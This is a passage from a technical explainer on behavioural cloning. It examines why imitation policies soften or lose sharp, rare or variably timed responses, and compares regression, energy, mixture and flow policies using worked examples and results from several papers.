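$$\frac{\Phi(1/9)-\Phi(0)}{0.5}\approx\frac{0.044}{0.5}\approx 0.09.$$

The mean is 9 per cent of the full speed, or 80 degrees per second, which moves the view by 1.3 degrees. The same calculation gives 3 per cent at 0.35 s and 16 per cent at 0.65 s. The policy therefore starts the turn slowly. After a degree or two, the view is at a heading where demonstrators spent almost no time, so the network has to interpolate between turning slowly and turning at full speed.

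Recording more often makes the first movement weaker, because fewer demonstrators start moving during a shorter frame. At 30 frames per second, the mean at 0.5 s would be 18 per cent of the full speed, and at 120 frames per second it would be about 4 per cent.

A policy that outputs the median or the most likely class still never turns, because the chance of starting in any one frame stays well below half. Sampling from the predicted probabilities now works much better. In each frame the policy starts a flick with the right probability, and once the view has moved, the policy can tell from the heading that a flick is under way and completes it. The starting times then have the same spread as the demonstrators', which is part of the appeal of policies that output a distribution. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, trained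 networks on recordings of people playing twelve games and also found that sampling actions from the predicted probabilities worked better than always taking the most likely one.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The variance in the first formula includes variation caused by anything that influenced the demonstrator but is missing from the observation. Two people who behave consistently can therefore look inconsistent in the data. One reason is reaction delay, since a person responds a fraction of a second after something appears on a screen and the recorder stores the response beside a later frame. People also anticipate events and act before the frame that would justify the action. Kanervisto and colleagues call the result a state-action mismatch.

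Kanervisto and colleagues measured the effect of reaction delay by pairing each recorded frame with the action from a few frames later, then retraining the networks. In the largest collection of Atari recordings, three of the five games improved significantly, with the largest gain at a shift of five frames, or 83 milliseconds. Ms. Pac-Man changed little, and Video Pinball did best with no shift. In a second Atari collection, the game had waited for the player before each step, which should shorten the delay. The gains there were smaller and came at a shift of two frames, or 33 milliseconds. In two scenarios of the shooting game Doom, a shift of 114 milliseconds helped slightly. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend pairing human actions with observations from about 100 milliseconds earlier. The networks still played far worse than people in most of the games, so reaction delay was only one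 of their problems.

If the delay never varied and the policy observed the time since the cue, the flick would be late but still sharp. A constant delay can blur a response when the policy observes distance instead. Suppose drivers decide to turn when they see a wall 1.2 m away and begin turning 0.1 s later. A driver travelling at 1 m/s starts the turn 1.1 m from the wall, and one travelling at 3 m/s starts it at 0.9 m. If the observation leaves out speed, the records at 1.0 m conflict, because the slower driver is already turning there and the faster one is not. Shifting every recorded action 0.1 s earlier puts both turns at 1.2 m. But no fixed shift can remove variation in the delay itself, so the flick's scatter of 0.15 s would remain.

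In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Observations from 1 to 17 steps earlier all predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current observation did. This could not have happened if people had acted only on the current observation. The measurement averages over whole demonstrations, so it shows that a delay is common but not how much the delay varies around a quick response.

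Demonstrations can also differ because of intentions that are hidden from the policy. A driver who has decided to pass the pillar on the left may look exactly like one who has decided to pass on the right until one of them turns the wheel. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) lists lasting differences between people that have the same effect: which hand they prefer, how large their movements are and how fast they work. A common response, described in *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (2024), is to give the policy the demonstrator's goal as an extra input. This separates the two groups of drivers if someone has recorded the goal or can infer it. It does little for the flick, because everyone has the same goal there.

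The policy may also lack a memory that the demonstrator had. Suppose the cue is a brief flash and the policy sees only the current frame, which looks the same throughout a 10-second run. A single flick takes up 1 per cent of that run, so the policy with the lowest squared error turns at 9 degrees per second throughout. *Energy-Score Stabilized Attentive Mixture-Density Policy* (2026) tested policies on grasping an object that moved back and forth. When the object moved at twice the normal speed, a diffusion policy that received the last 0.2 s of observations succeeded in 20-odd per cent of attempts, compared with 45 per cent for a policy with a running memory of about 20 s. The two policies also differed in other ways, so memory may not account for the whole gap.

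Adding memory can also harm learning. Kanervisto and colleagues left past frames out of their networks' input because extra information can introduce misleading correlations. They give an example from Doom, where firing the plasma weapon produces a lasting blue flash. Many frames in which the player is firing contain the flash, so a network learns to fire when the flash appears, even though the flash is a result of firing.

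A policy with memory may also rely on elapsed time. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) tried to predict how many repetitions of a task a demonstrator had completed from the elapsed time alone. About 89 per cent of the predictions were right for a simulated picking task, and 75 and 62 per cent for two collections of robot demonstrations. A policy that relied on this correlation would be like the one that saw only the time since the cue. The paper's evidence that policies do rely on it comes entirely from simulation.

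To measure how often demonstrators disagree, Datres and colleagues grouped the action sequences that followed similar observations and counted the groups, ignoring any that held less than 2.5 per cent of the actions. Five standard simulated benchmarks averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 groups per observation, and regression policies remained competitive on them. The tissue-grasping data averaged 2.3 groups for sequences of 30 steps. Averaging over left and right is therefore probably not the main problem on the simulated benchmarks. But an average over a whole dataset can hide brief disagreements. If demonstrators split into two groups at one observation in 20, the average would be only 1.05, and that one observation could be the start of a flick.

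### Rare responses

A policy can also lose a response on which all the demonstrators agree, if the response is rare enough. Bishop's analysis shows when this can happen. Averaged over all observations, the part of the squared error that depends on the network $f$ is

$$\int \left(f(o)-m(o)\right)^2 p(o)\,do,$$

where $p(o)$ is how often each observation occurs. A perfectly flexible network can match $m(o)$ everywhere, and then the frequencies make no difference. A real network has a limited size, limited training time and often a penalty on its weights, so some error remains. Error costs least at observations that seldom occur.

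The turn at the wall shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a policy drives straight on the approach, as demonstrated, and outputs a single rate $y$ during the turn, where the demonstrated rate was 180 degrees per second. Let $\rho$ be the turn's share of all the records. The weight cost of a ramp of fixed width was proportional to its height, so let the penalty be 2 for each degree per second. Training then minimises

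$$\rho\,(180-y)^2+2y, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad y=180-\frac{1}{\rho}.$$

When the turn makes up 20 per cent of the data, the policy turns at 175 degrees per second. If longer approaches reduce that share to 2 per cent, it turns at 130 degrees per second. Below about 0.6 per cent, it doesn't turn. The demonstrated turn is the same in every case, and only the amount of straight driving around it changes.

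Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, analyse this for data that contain several behaviours, each in its own region of states. They show that the total loss is the sum of the behaviours' separate losses, each multiplied by its share of the data:

$$L=\sum_i \rho_i L_i .$$

For a simple policy with one adjustable number, they prove that training produces the average of the numbers that suit each behaviour, weighted by each behaviour's share of the data. For neural networks, they prove only an upper limit on each behaviour's loss, $L_i \le L/\rho_i$, where $L$ is the total loss and $\rho_i$ is the behaviour's share of the data. If training ends with a total loss of 0.01, a behaviour that makes up 90 per cent of the data can have a loss of at most about 0.011, but one that makes up 1 per cent can have a loss as high as 1. This limit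 is a worst case and doesn't show that training puts the error in the rare behaviour.

Experiments with a simulated robot arm suggest that policies often do worse on actions that are rarer in their training data. In one task, the arm learned to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. Some policies learned from 21 demonstrations for each position, and others from 9 for one position and 27 for each of the other two. Whichever position was underrepresented had a significantly lower success rate. In a second task, the arm had to open a drawer or move a sliding door, depending on whether a light was on. Changing the balance from 15 demonstrations of each action to 10 of one and 20 of the other significantly reduced success on the rarer action.

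The total number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the rare behaviour made up a smaller share of the data and had fewer examples. To restore its share without adding examples, Parekh and colleagues repeated the rare demonstrations until every behaviour had equal weight. The resulting policies performed about as well as those trained on balanced data, except when the block was on the right. A switch often obstructed the arm there, and Parekh and colleagues suggest that this position needed more varied demonstrations, which repetition cannot provide. For the other behaviours, the small share seems to have caused most of the drop in performance.

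Equal weights are a crude remedy, because some behaviours are harder to learn than others. An earlier method, Re-Mix, first trains a reference policy on the original data. It then raises the weight of any behaviour on which the new policy's loss is well above the reference policy's. This greatly improved performance on the sliding-door task when that task was rare, but somewhat worsened it on the drawer task. When the data contained two good demonstrations for every poor one, Re-Mix lowered the success rate, because the reference policy had already learned the good demonstrations well and Re-Mix shifted weight to the poor ones.

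Parekh and colleagues propose a different reference, the lowest loss that each behaviour can reach with the best possible mixture of all the data. Their method searches for that mixture by adjusting the weights, taking a training step and checking whether the behaviour's loss went down. It then balances the data so that every behaviour is equally far from its own best loss. On the block-picking data with good and poor demonstrations, it gave the good ones 94 per cent of the weight, while Re-Mix gave them 47 per cent. Policies trained with the new weights succeeded significantly more often than those trained with Re-Mix at two of the three block positions, but the methods did not differ significantly on the drawer and sliding-door task. When all the demonstrations were good but unevenly distributed, the new weights significantly improved every behaviour in both tasks.

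These methods need someone to divide the data into behaviours first, which for a flick means marking the few frames that contain it. They also balance how closely the policy imitates each behaviour, rather than how often it succeeds. Parekh and colleagues compare dropping a ball into a large bin with throwing it at a moving target, where a small error that is harmless in the drop would ruin the throw.

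Reweighting also cannot repair disagreement about timing. If every record at a given observation gets the same extra weight, the mean there doesn't change. Giving extra weight only to the records in which the demonstrator is turning does change the mean. For the policy that sees only the time since the cue, a tenfold weight on those records raises the peak from 26 to 78 per cent of the demonstrated speed, but it also makes the policy turn for longer, so the view swings through about 370 degrees instead of 90.

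## Whether policies that output a distribution keep sharp responses

There is good evidence that policies that represent a whole distribution of actions can choose between routes, but much weaker evidence that they turn more sharply, and some of it suggests the opposite. The usual argument for these policies is that averaging can't weaken a response if the policy never outputs an average. Where half the demonstrators turn left and half turn right, such a policy can turn left on one run and right on the next, at full strength both times. This argument might seem to extend to every sharp response, since a policy that can jump between left and right should also be able to jump from driving straight to turning.

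### How each kind of policy produces a jump

The network inside each of these policies is still a continuous function, so the jump has to come from a later rule that picks one action out of many.

The simplest version uses discretised actions, where the network gives a probability to each action in a fixed set. Suppose the probability of turning rises from 49 to 51 per cent as the vehicle moves from 1.06 m to 1.04 m from the wall. A policy that always takes the most likely action jumps straight from zero to 180 degrees per second within those 2 cm.

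Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, built an agent that plays a first-person shooting game from the screen image, using mouse movements to turn and aim. At first the network output the mouse movement as continuous numbers and was trained on squared error. When the agent had a choice of two paths, it aimed at a point midway between them. Having the network choose from 19 horizontal steps and 13 vertical steps worked better. The horizontal steps run from -300 to 300, spaced 2 units apart near zero and 100 apart at the ends, because aiming needs finer adjustments than large turns do. A finer grid would allow more precise control but would need more data.

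Pearce and Zhu's agent takes the most probable mouse step, because drawing steps at random from the predicted probabilities made the movement jerky and unnatural. They kept random draws for reloading, jumping and firing, because these actions seldom reach a probability of one half and the agent would otherwise hardly ever perform them. A quick turn with variable timing is also improbable at any given moment, but the agent still takes the most probable mouse step, so it can miss the turn. A fine grid can make this worse by dividing the probability of turning among several step sizes. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the demonstrator is turning, spread evenly over three sizes of step, each size gets 20 per cent and the agent chooses "no movement", which has 40 per cent.

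A mixture density network, the kind Bishop proposed in 1994, avoids the grid. It outputs the weights, centres and widths of several bell curves:

$$p(a\mid o)=\sum_k w_k(o)\,\mathcal N\!\left(a;\,\mu_k(o),\,\sigma_k^2(o)\right).$$

Near the wall, one curve can stay centred on a turn rate of zero and another on 180 while the weight shifts from the first to the second. A gradual change in the weights is therefore enough to produce a full-strength turn.

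Florence and colleagues used energy minimisation. Their network receives an observation together with a candidate action and outputs one number, the energy. The policy searches for the action with the lowest energy:

$$\hat a=\arg\min_{a} E_\theta(o,a).$$

Training lowers the energy of each demonstrated action relative to generated counter-examples. At a given distance from the wall, the energy then has a valley at each plausible turn rate. Suppose the valley at zero always has energy 0, and the valley at 180 degrees per second has energy $d-1.05$, where $d$ is the distance in metres. At 1.06 m the turning valley is at 0.01, so the policy drives straight. At 1.04 m it is at -0.01, so the policy turns. The energies barely change between these two distances, so the network doesn't need the large weights that a regression network needs for a narrow ramp.

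Flow policies, like diffusion policies, refine noise into an action. Training mixes a demonstrated action $a$ with random noise $z$ to give $I_t=ta+(1-t)z$, and the network learns to predict the direction $a-z$. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise at $t=0$ and follows the predicted direction until $t=1$.

The pillar from the previous section shows how this separates left from right. Count a left turn at 90 degrees per second as $+1$ and a right turn as $-1$, and let them be equally common. If refinement has reached the value $x$ at time $t$, the average of the demonstrated actions that could have led there is

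$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{t\,x}{(1-t)^2}\right).$$

The slope of this curve at $x=0$ is 2 when $t=0.5$ and 90 when $t=0.9$, so refinement pushes neighbouring values apart mainly near the end. With nine equal steps, the last two multiply small differences near $x=0$ by about 8 and then about 72. Almost any positive starting noise ends as a left turn, and almost any negative noise ends as a right turn. The vehicle has to turn at 54 degrees per second or faster to clear the pillar, and only about 3 in 10,000 random starts produce a slower turn. A trained network has to reproduce those steep final steps to clear the pillar as reliably.

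The result also depends on the policy drawing random noise. Engineers sometimes start from zero noise every time to make the behaviour repeatable. When the action is a single number, an ideal flow keeps the starting values in order, so zero noise always leads to the median action. At the pillar that means driving straight ahead, and for the flick it means holding still.

### Energy minimisation on tasks with a jump

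Florence and colleagues compared energy minimisation with squared error on one-dimensional functions, using almost identical networks. At a jump, the energy model switched directly from one side to the other, while the squared-error network passed through every intermediate value. The energy model stayed sharp when the function had more jumps. It also followed noise, behaving much like a lookup of the nearest example when the training outputs were random.

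Florence and colleagues used a particle task that tests a sharp response almost in isolation, because it involves no images, human inconsistencies or alternative solutions. A simulated particle has to visit one goal and then another, and the demonstrator switches abruptly to the second goal once the particle is near the first. The researchers kept the number of demonstrations at 2,000 and raised the number of dimensions from 1 to 32. Energy policies reached 95 per cent success in up to 16 dimensions, and squared-error policies did so in up to 8. Looking up the nearest demonstration worked well only in one dimension.

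The same 2,000 demonstrations cover the space more thinly as the number of dimensions grows. The result fits the earlier account, in which wider gaps between records widen a regression policy's transition. But success measures the switch only indirectly, and the squared-error policies may also have failed for other reasons.

On a simulated arm that pushed a block to one target and then another, energy policies succeeded in 99.0 per cent of attempts, squared-error policies in 89.7 per cent and a mixture density network in 99.7 per cent. But when the arm had one target and the policies received camera images instead of exact positions, the mixture network fell to 10.0 per cent, against 87.0 for squared error and 100 for energy policies. A network that can represent several groups of actions can still perform badly if it is hard to train. Energy policies did better than squared-error policies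 on one set of human demonstrations of kitchen tasks, scoring 3.37 against 1.76, but worse on another, mixed set, scoring 1.51 against 2.15.

### When a smooth sampler drops a route or invents one

A policy that turns noise into actions can also soften its behaviour if the action changes too gradually with the noise. To make this precise, Datres and colleagues call each separate group of valid actions, such as those that pass the pillar on the left, a mode. They say a policy represents a mode if it gives that mode a probability greater than a chosen threshold $\tau$.

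Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between actions in different modes, and $L$ the Lipschitz constant of the sampler, meaning the most the action can change per unit of noise. Two noise values that lead to different modes must then be at least $\Delta/L$ apart. Because the sampler is continuous, some noise values between them produce actions in neither mode.

At the pillar, the useless turn rates run from 54 degrees per second right to 54 left, so $\Delta$ is 108. If $L$ is also 108, the gap in the noise is at least one unit wide. When the gap is centred on zero, 38 per cent of random draws fall into it and the vehicle hits the pillar. Making the sampler ten times as steep reduces this to 4 per cent. The policy could also keep its gentle slope and place the gap between 2 and 3, where draws are rare. Then only 2 per cent of draws hit the pillar, but one of the two routes has a probability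 of just over 0.1 per cent, which counts as dropped under a threshold of 1 per cent.

Datres and colleagues prove a general version. If the policy represents $N$ modes and gives a total probability $B$ to actions outside every mode, then

$$L\,B \;\ge\; (N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\varphi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ is the point with a share $\tau$ of the curve below it. The proof draws a margin of width $\Delta/2L$ around each region of noise that leads to a mode. The margins can't overlap, they lead to no valid action, and a standard inequality for bell curves gives the least probability they can contain, however many dimensions the noise has. With a threshold of 1 per cent and 16 modes, keeping invalid actions below 1 per cent requires $L$ to be about 20 times $\Delta$. Methods that stabilise training by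 limiting a network's steepness can therefore make a generative policy lose modes.

In their navigation tasks, they took pairs of noise values that sent a flow policy along different routes, then tried 101 evenly spaced values on the line between each pair. On the tasks with two and four routes, the sharpest changes they found were about 8 and 18 times the distance between routes per unit of noise, respectively. Almost none of the intermediate paths were invalid, and the policy succeeded in more than 90 per cent of runs. On the two tasks with 16 routes, the sharpest changes were only 1.7 and 2.6 times that distance per unit of noise. The policy still reached nearly every route, but roughly half of the intermediate paths were invalid ones that nobody had demonstrated, and it succeeded in only 44 and 49 per cent of runs. The 16-route tasks are harder in other ways, so sharpness may not explain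 the whole drop.

Datres and colleagues also tested policies that use a hidden code. During training, an encoder converts the demonstrated action into a code that indicates which route the demonstrator took. In use, the policy draws a code at random. A penalty during training keeps the codes close to the distribution the policy will later draw from, but a heavy penalty erases the information about the route. On the two-route task, success was 97 per cent with a penalty weight of 0.01, 17 per cent with a weight of about 0.3 and zero with 0.6. On the four-route task, success was already zero with a weight of 0.04. ACT, a well-known policy of this type, has a default weight of 10, which they consider likely to leave it with a single mode.

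A policy can lose a mode and still succeed. In the tissue-grasping task that regression always failed, 45 demonstrations approached from one side and 45 from the other. One hidden-code policy collapsed onto a single side during training, so it did not reproduce this even split, but it still succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts.

### Matched networks on 28 benchmarks

Researchers often credited the success of diffusion and flow policies in robotics to their handling of such choices. Pan and colleagues suspected that the networks accounted for more of the success, because earlier comparisons had tended to give the generative policy a newer design. They trained regression policies on the same networks by feeding in zeros in place of the noise. Their 28 benchmarks covered positions, camera images, three-dimensional point clouds and language instructions.

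Flow beat regression by more than 5 per cent on only a handful of tasks, all requiring high precision. The largest gap was on Tool-Hang, a simulated insertion task that requires very exact gripper positioning, where flow succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts and regression in 58. The choice of network often mattered more than the kind of output. On the Transport task with camera images, regression averaged 87 per cent and flow 77 with one transformer network, but with another, regression averaged 56 and flow 83.

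If flow does better on Tool-Hang because demonstrators disagree, the actions sampled from the trained policy should form several distinct groups. Pan and colleagues checked states where a choice seemed most likely, such as the point where people had paused for different lengths of time before inserting the tool. The sampled actions formed a single cluster. They then replaced each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples, which should make the policy fail if some samples go left and others right. Success on Tool-Hang fell only from 80 to 76 per cent. On Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, it fell from 97 to 95 per cent, and on a kitchen task from 99 to 97.

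They also removed disagreement from the data by recording new demonstrations with a trained flow policy that always started from zero noise, so each observation had exactly one action. With these demonstrations, flow succeeded in 72 per cent of attempts and regression in 64 per cent. The gap shrank from 20 points to 8, which suggests that disagreement in the human data matters more than the other two tests imply, but the remaining gap means it can't be the whole explanation. The comparison isn't exact, because the new demonstrations also came from a machine instead of people.

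In another test, closer to the flick, they recorded a policy that they had delayed from time to time, which puts conflicting actions at similar observations. Averaged over three networks, regression succeeded in 44 per cent of attempts on these recordings and flow in 52 per cent, compared with 41 and 56 per cent on recordings without delays. Irregular pauses therefore did not increase flow's advantage. But nothing in Tool-Hang moves away while the robot waits, whereas a turn at a wall or a flick towards a moving target has a deadline.

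Pan and colleagues explain the lack of visible disagreement by the many quantities in each observation and the small number of demonstrations. Two people almost never record conflicting actions at nearly the same observation, so a network can learn a separate action for each observation and switch quickly between them. This agrees with Datres and colleagues, who found close to one group of actions per observation in the standard simulated benchmarks.

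### Whether refinement makes a policy steeper

A policy must be steep to switch actions quickly between neighbouring observations. Deeper networks can represent steeper functions, and a flow policy runs its network several times for each action, so the repeated passes might help. Pan and colleagues tested this on $\sin(1/x)$, which oscillates faster as $x$ approaches zero. They trained small four-layer networks on 1,024 samples.

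Neither method reproduced the fastest oscillations. Regression flattened them towards their average, as expected from spectral bias. The flow policy produced scattered values, and when the researchers fixed its starting noise at zero, it gave the same average as regression. It had learned the fast oscillations as if they were disagreement in the data.

This suggests that if a flow policy cannot locate the switch at the wall exactly, it might sometimes drive straight and sometimes turn at full strength within the uncertain stretch, provided it starts from random noise. Regression would turn at an intermediate rate there. The flow policy would keep the size of the turn, but the timing would become partly random. With zero noise, the turn could lose its full strength as well.

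Pan and colleagues also prove a limit for cases where the demonstrated actions at each observation form a single peak. For a bell curve with variance $v$, suppose the direction the network predicts changes by at most $S$ per unit change in the observation. Then the final action changes by at most

$$S\,\sqrt{1+v}$$

per unit, even with infinitely many refinement steps. With actions scaled so that $v$ is at most 1, repeated refinement adds at most 41 per cent to the steepness that the network already has. The result doesn't apply to the pillar, where the actions form two peaks.

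They then measured the steepness of trained policies. At 100 of the most ambiguous states in each dataset, they nudged the demonstrator's action in 64 random ways, ran each one in the simulator, and recorded how much the policy's next action changed relative to the nudge. This limits the test to states the robot can reach.

| Task and observation | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, positions | 0.90 | 0.45 |
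| Push-T, images | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen, positions | 14.07 | 12.43 |
| Tool-Hang, positions | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| Tool-Hang, images | 1.65 | 1.37 |

Regression was steeper than flow in every case, so extra steepness can't explain why flow does better on precise tasks. The table also doesn't show that regression responds more sharply where it should. Pan and colleagues find that regression becomes more sensitive away from the demonstrated states, and an erratic policy scores high on this measure, as does one that switches at the right time.

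### Two passes without a distribution

To find out what does help, Pan and colleagues took the flow policy apart. Besides representing a distribution, it receives noise during training and it refines its answer in several steps, each with its own training target. They built a policy with only the noise and the refinement, called the minimal iterative policy, which runs the network twice. Its training minimises

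$$\mathbb E\left[\left\lVert \pi_\theta(o,0,0)-a\right\rVert^2+\left\lVert \pi_\theta(o,\,0.9a+0.1z,\,0.9)-a\right\rVert^2\right].$$

On the first pass, the network predicts the action from the observation alone. On the second, it learns to recover the action from a slightly noisy copy. When the policy runs, it multiplies its first prediction by 0.9 and feeds the result back in without adding noise, so it gives one fixed action for each observation.

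They also trained versions with only one of the two ingredients. The success rates below are for Tool-Hang, with the same type of network throughout.

| Policy | Outputs a distribution | Noise in training | Passes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | No | No | 1 | 46% |
| Noise only | No | Yes | 1 | 54% |
| Second pass only | No | No | 2 | 33% |
| Minimal iterative policy | No | Yes | 2 | 74% |
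| Flow | Yes | Yes | 9 | 66% |

Noise alone helped little, and a second pass without noise made results worse, but the two together matched or beat flow. Noise is probably needed because the first prediction is never perfect, and a network trained only on clean inputs handles imperfect ones badly. The two-pass policy also performed about as well as flow on most of the other difficult tasks.

The two-pass policy trains on squared error, but it doesn't always output an average. When 70 per cent of demonstrators pass the pillar on the left, the first pass gives the mean, a left turn of 36 degrees per second, which would hit the pillar. An ideal second pass would treat this as a noisy left turn and return almost exactly 90. With an even split, the first pass gives zero, which is equally far from both turns, so the second pass favours neither side. In the flick example, where at most 26 per cent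 of demonstrators are turning at any moment, the second pass would change the weak turn to no turn. A real network may not do this as cleanly, since the noise in training is small and the second pass is rarely trained on inputs so far from a demonstrated action.

Pan and colleagues call the benefit manifold adherence, meaning that when the robot strays, the policy's actions stay close to the kind the expert would give. To measure it, they disturb a demonstrated run, query the policy for an action, and compute how much of that action lies outside the space spanned by the expert's actions at neighbouring states. That amount was smaller for the two-pass policy and flow than for the other policies. In Push-T, a flow policy with more refinement steps planned paths around the side of the block, while one with fewer steps ran straight into it.

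Nobody has explained why this happens. Earlier theory shows that generative models learn to stay on the surface where their training data lie, but regression should learn this too. Pan and colleagues found that simple arguments based on linear models do not account for the difference either.

The measure also misses softened turns. If the expert's actions at neighbouring states are turn rates of zero and 180 degrees per second, the space they span includes every rate in between, so a turn at 90 would have no stray component. Low scores suggest coherent movements, such as arm joints that move together as the expert's did, but they don't show that a switch kept its full strength.

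### Where the results conflict

The papers agree about choices between separate routes. An illustration in Pan and colleagues shows that when the same observation has two groups of actions, regression predicts an action between them, while a generative policy learns both. Datres and colleagues found the same in their own tasks and describe their nearly even results on the standard benchmarks as consistent with those of Pan and colleagues.

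The results are harder to reconcile when the demonstrated action jumps and the demonstrator is perfectly consistent. Here Florence and colleagues found a clear advantage for energy minimisation, and Pan and colleagues found none for flow. Both can be right, because a flow policy's action is a continuous function of the observation when its noise is fixed, while the action that minimises an energy function can jump from one local minimum to another. Flow's failure on $\sin(1/x)$ is therefore weak evidence about energy minimisation.

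The 28 benchmarks don't settle whether policies that output a distribution keep sharp responses either, because none of them isolates a switch as the particle task does. The particle task compared energy policies with squared-error networks from 2021, and Pan and colleagues have since shown how much the choice of network can change such a comparison. Training their regression, two-pass and flow policies on the particle task would test this directly.

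Equal success also doesn't show that two policies behave alike. A policy can hang the tool more slowly than the demonstrators did, or always grasp the tissue from one side. Pan and colleagues checked one aspect of behavior in the kitchen task, where people complete four subtasks, such as opening a cabinet or turning a knob, in any order. They ran each policy 1,000 times from the same set of starting conditions and counted the orders. Regression and the two-pass policy varied the order about as much as flow did, with or without random noise.

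A deterministic policy can vary the order of subtasks because the runs start from slightly different observations, and these small differences send it down different routes. This is good evidence that regression doesn't always reduce varied demonstrations to one compromise, and also evidence that it can switch steeply between large-scale choices. But the order of subtasks is a coarse measure. Two policies could open the same cabinet at the same point in the sequence even if one reaches for it at half the speed of the other.

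### Which data favour which policy

If an automatic controller recorded the demonstrations at the wall, always turning at exactly 1.0 m, and the policy observes that distance accurately, there is no disagreement for a distribution to represent. A regression policy with a modern network and closely spaced records is then a reasonable choice. Energy minimisation might switch more cleanly between the records, though the evidence for that comes mostly from small problems. If the task also requires great precision, the Tool-Hang results support using two or more passes with noise in training.

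When demonstrations take separate routes from the same observation, the policy needs to be able to keep them apart. Suitable choices include flow, a mixture or a hidden code with a light penalty. The policy's sampler also has to be steep enough, which engineers can check by drawing many actions at one observation and counting how many routes appear and how many actions are invalid. A policy that has settled on a single route is acceptable if any route will do, but not if the aim is to reproduce how people divide between routes.

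When the timing of a response varies between demonstrations, as in the flick example, the policy must observe its own heading and sample its actions at random. Averaging 64 samples, starting from zero noise or taking the most likely step would each lose the full-speed turn, although the first two barely lower benchmark scores. Predicting the whole flick as one action chunk keeps its frames consistent, but chunks delay the policy's reaction to anything new.

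Some variation in the demonstrations isn't worth keeping. If people's hands tremble or the recorder adds noise, a policy that reproduces the full distribution will reproduce that too, while regression averages it out. In a shooting game, the recorded mouse movements include both trembling and quick turns. Pearce and Zhu's policy took the most probable step, which made its aim smoother but risked losing rare quick turns.

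## How a softened response plays out when the policy acts

In a rollout, a late or weak turn uses up some of the small margin between the vehicle and the wall. The error also changes what the policy observes next, so a mistake that the vehicle could have survived may lead to a crash.

### The margin at the wall

A vehicle that moves at speed $v$ while turning at a constant rate $\omega$ follows a circle of radius $v/\omega$, with the rate in radians per second. The demonstrated 180 degrees per second is $\pi$ radians per second, so at 2 m/s the radius is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64 m. A quarter circle brings the vehicle one radius closer to the wall. If the turn begins $\tau$ seconds after the vehicle passes the 1.0 m mark, the distance left at the end is

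$$c = 1.0 - v\tau - \frac{v}{\omega}.$$

The demonstrator starts turning on time and clears the wall by 0.36 m. At half the demonstrated turn rate, the turning radius is 1.27 m, and the vehicle hits the wall after turning through 52 degrees. The slowest turn that clears the wall is about 115 degrees per second, or 64 per cent of the demonstrated rate.

A turn at the full rate fails if it starts more than 0.18 s late, because the vehicle covers the spare 0.36 m in that time. A shorter delay can also cause failure when combined with a slower turn. For example, a turn that starts 0.1 s late has to reach 143 degrees per second.

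A softened turn often builds up gradually. If the turn rate rises steadily from zero to 180 degrees per second, starting at 1.0 m, the vehicle loses about as much distance as it would by delaying a full-rate turn by half the rise time. A rise time of 0.2 s leaves a margin of 0.16 m, and 0.37 s leaves no margin.

A gradual turn is safe if it starts early enough. A vehicle that begins turning at 1.4 m and takes 0.4 s to reach the full rate ends up 0.37 m from the wall, almost exactly where the demonstrator did. The smallest-weight fit doesn't cause a crash because it turns early.

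### From one error to the next

The formula assumes that the policy completes the turn correctly after starting late. But a late start takes the vehicle through combinations of distance and heading that no demonstrator visited. When the demonstrator had turned 30 degrees, the wall was 0.68 m away. A vehicle that starts the turn 0.1 s late is only 0.48 m from the wall at that heading.

Suppose one policy stops turning when the heading reaches 90 degrees, and another stops when the wall is 0.36 m away. On the demonstrated path these happen at the same moment, so both policies fit the recorded turn equally well. If the turn starts 0.1 s late, the policy that uses heading completes it with 0.16 m to spare. The policy that uses distance stops turning at 43 degrees and hits the wall a quarter of a second later.

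How fast a deviation grows depends on how the policy reacts to it. Suppose the vehicle comes out of its turn pointing one degree towards the wall. If the policy doesn't react, the vehicle drifts 3.5 cm closer every second. A policy that steers away as the wall gets nearer removes the error, while one that steers towards the wall makes the vehicle drift faster and faster. If every demonstrator drove exactly parallel to the wall, the data don't show which reaction is right.

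### Exponential growth with a smooth expert

Errors can grow exponentially even when the task contains no abrupt response. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this under assumptions that seem to favour the learner. The expert always gives the same action in the same state, and its actions vary smoothly from state to state. The machine is stable, in that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody reacts. The learner receives $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each. It doesn't know how the machine responds to actions, and it can't experiment.

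The theorem covers what Simchowitz and colleagues call simple policies. These act on the current state alone, their average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness is the same in every state. A regression policy with a smooth activation is simple in this sense. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the error, up to a constant, that a good learner can reach on the demonstrated states. Then for any method that produces simple policies, the family contains a problem on which the error in rollouts is at least

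$$C\,\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $L$ limits the policy's steepness and $M$ limits how quickly that steepness can change.

The factor $1.05^H$ doubles about every 14 steps and reaches about 130 after 100 steps, which is five seconds at 20 steps per second. If $\varepsilon_n$ is proportional to $1/n$, doubling the number of demonstrations offsets only about 14 more steps. The growth stops at the cap $1/(ML^2)$, which is lower for policies that can be steeper.

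The proof relies on two machines, A and B, that the demonstrations can't tell apart. In its core, the state has two coordinates. The demonstrations show only how the experts react along one of them, where both act identically. The expert keeps the other coordinate at zero, but the learner makes a small mistake in an earlier step that moves it off zero. At every later step this deviation is multiplied by

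$$1.5 + a \;\text{ on machine A},\qquad a - 0.875 \;\text{ on machine B},$$

where $a$ is the strength of the learner's reaction. (These numbers set the construction's one free parameter to its largest value.)

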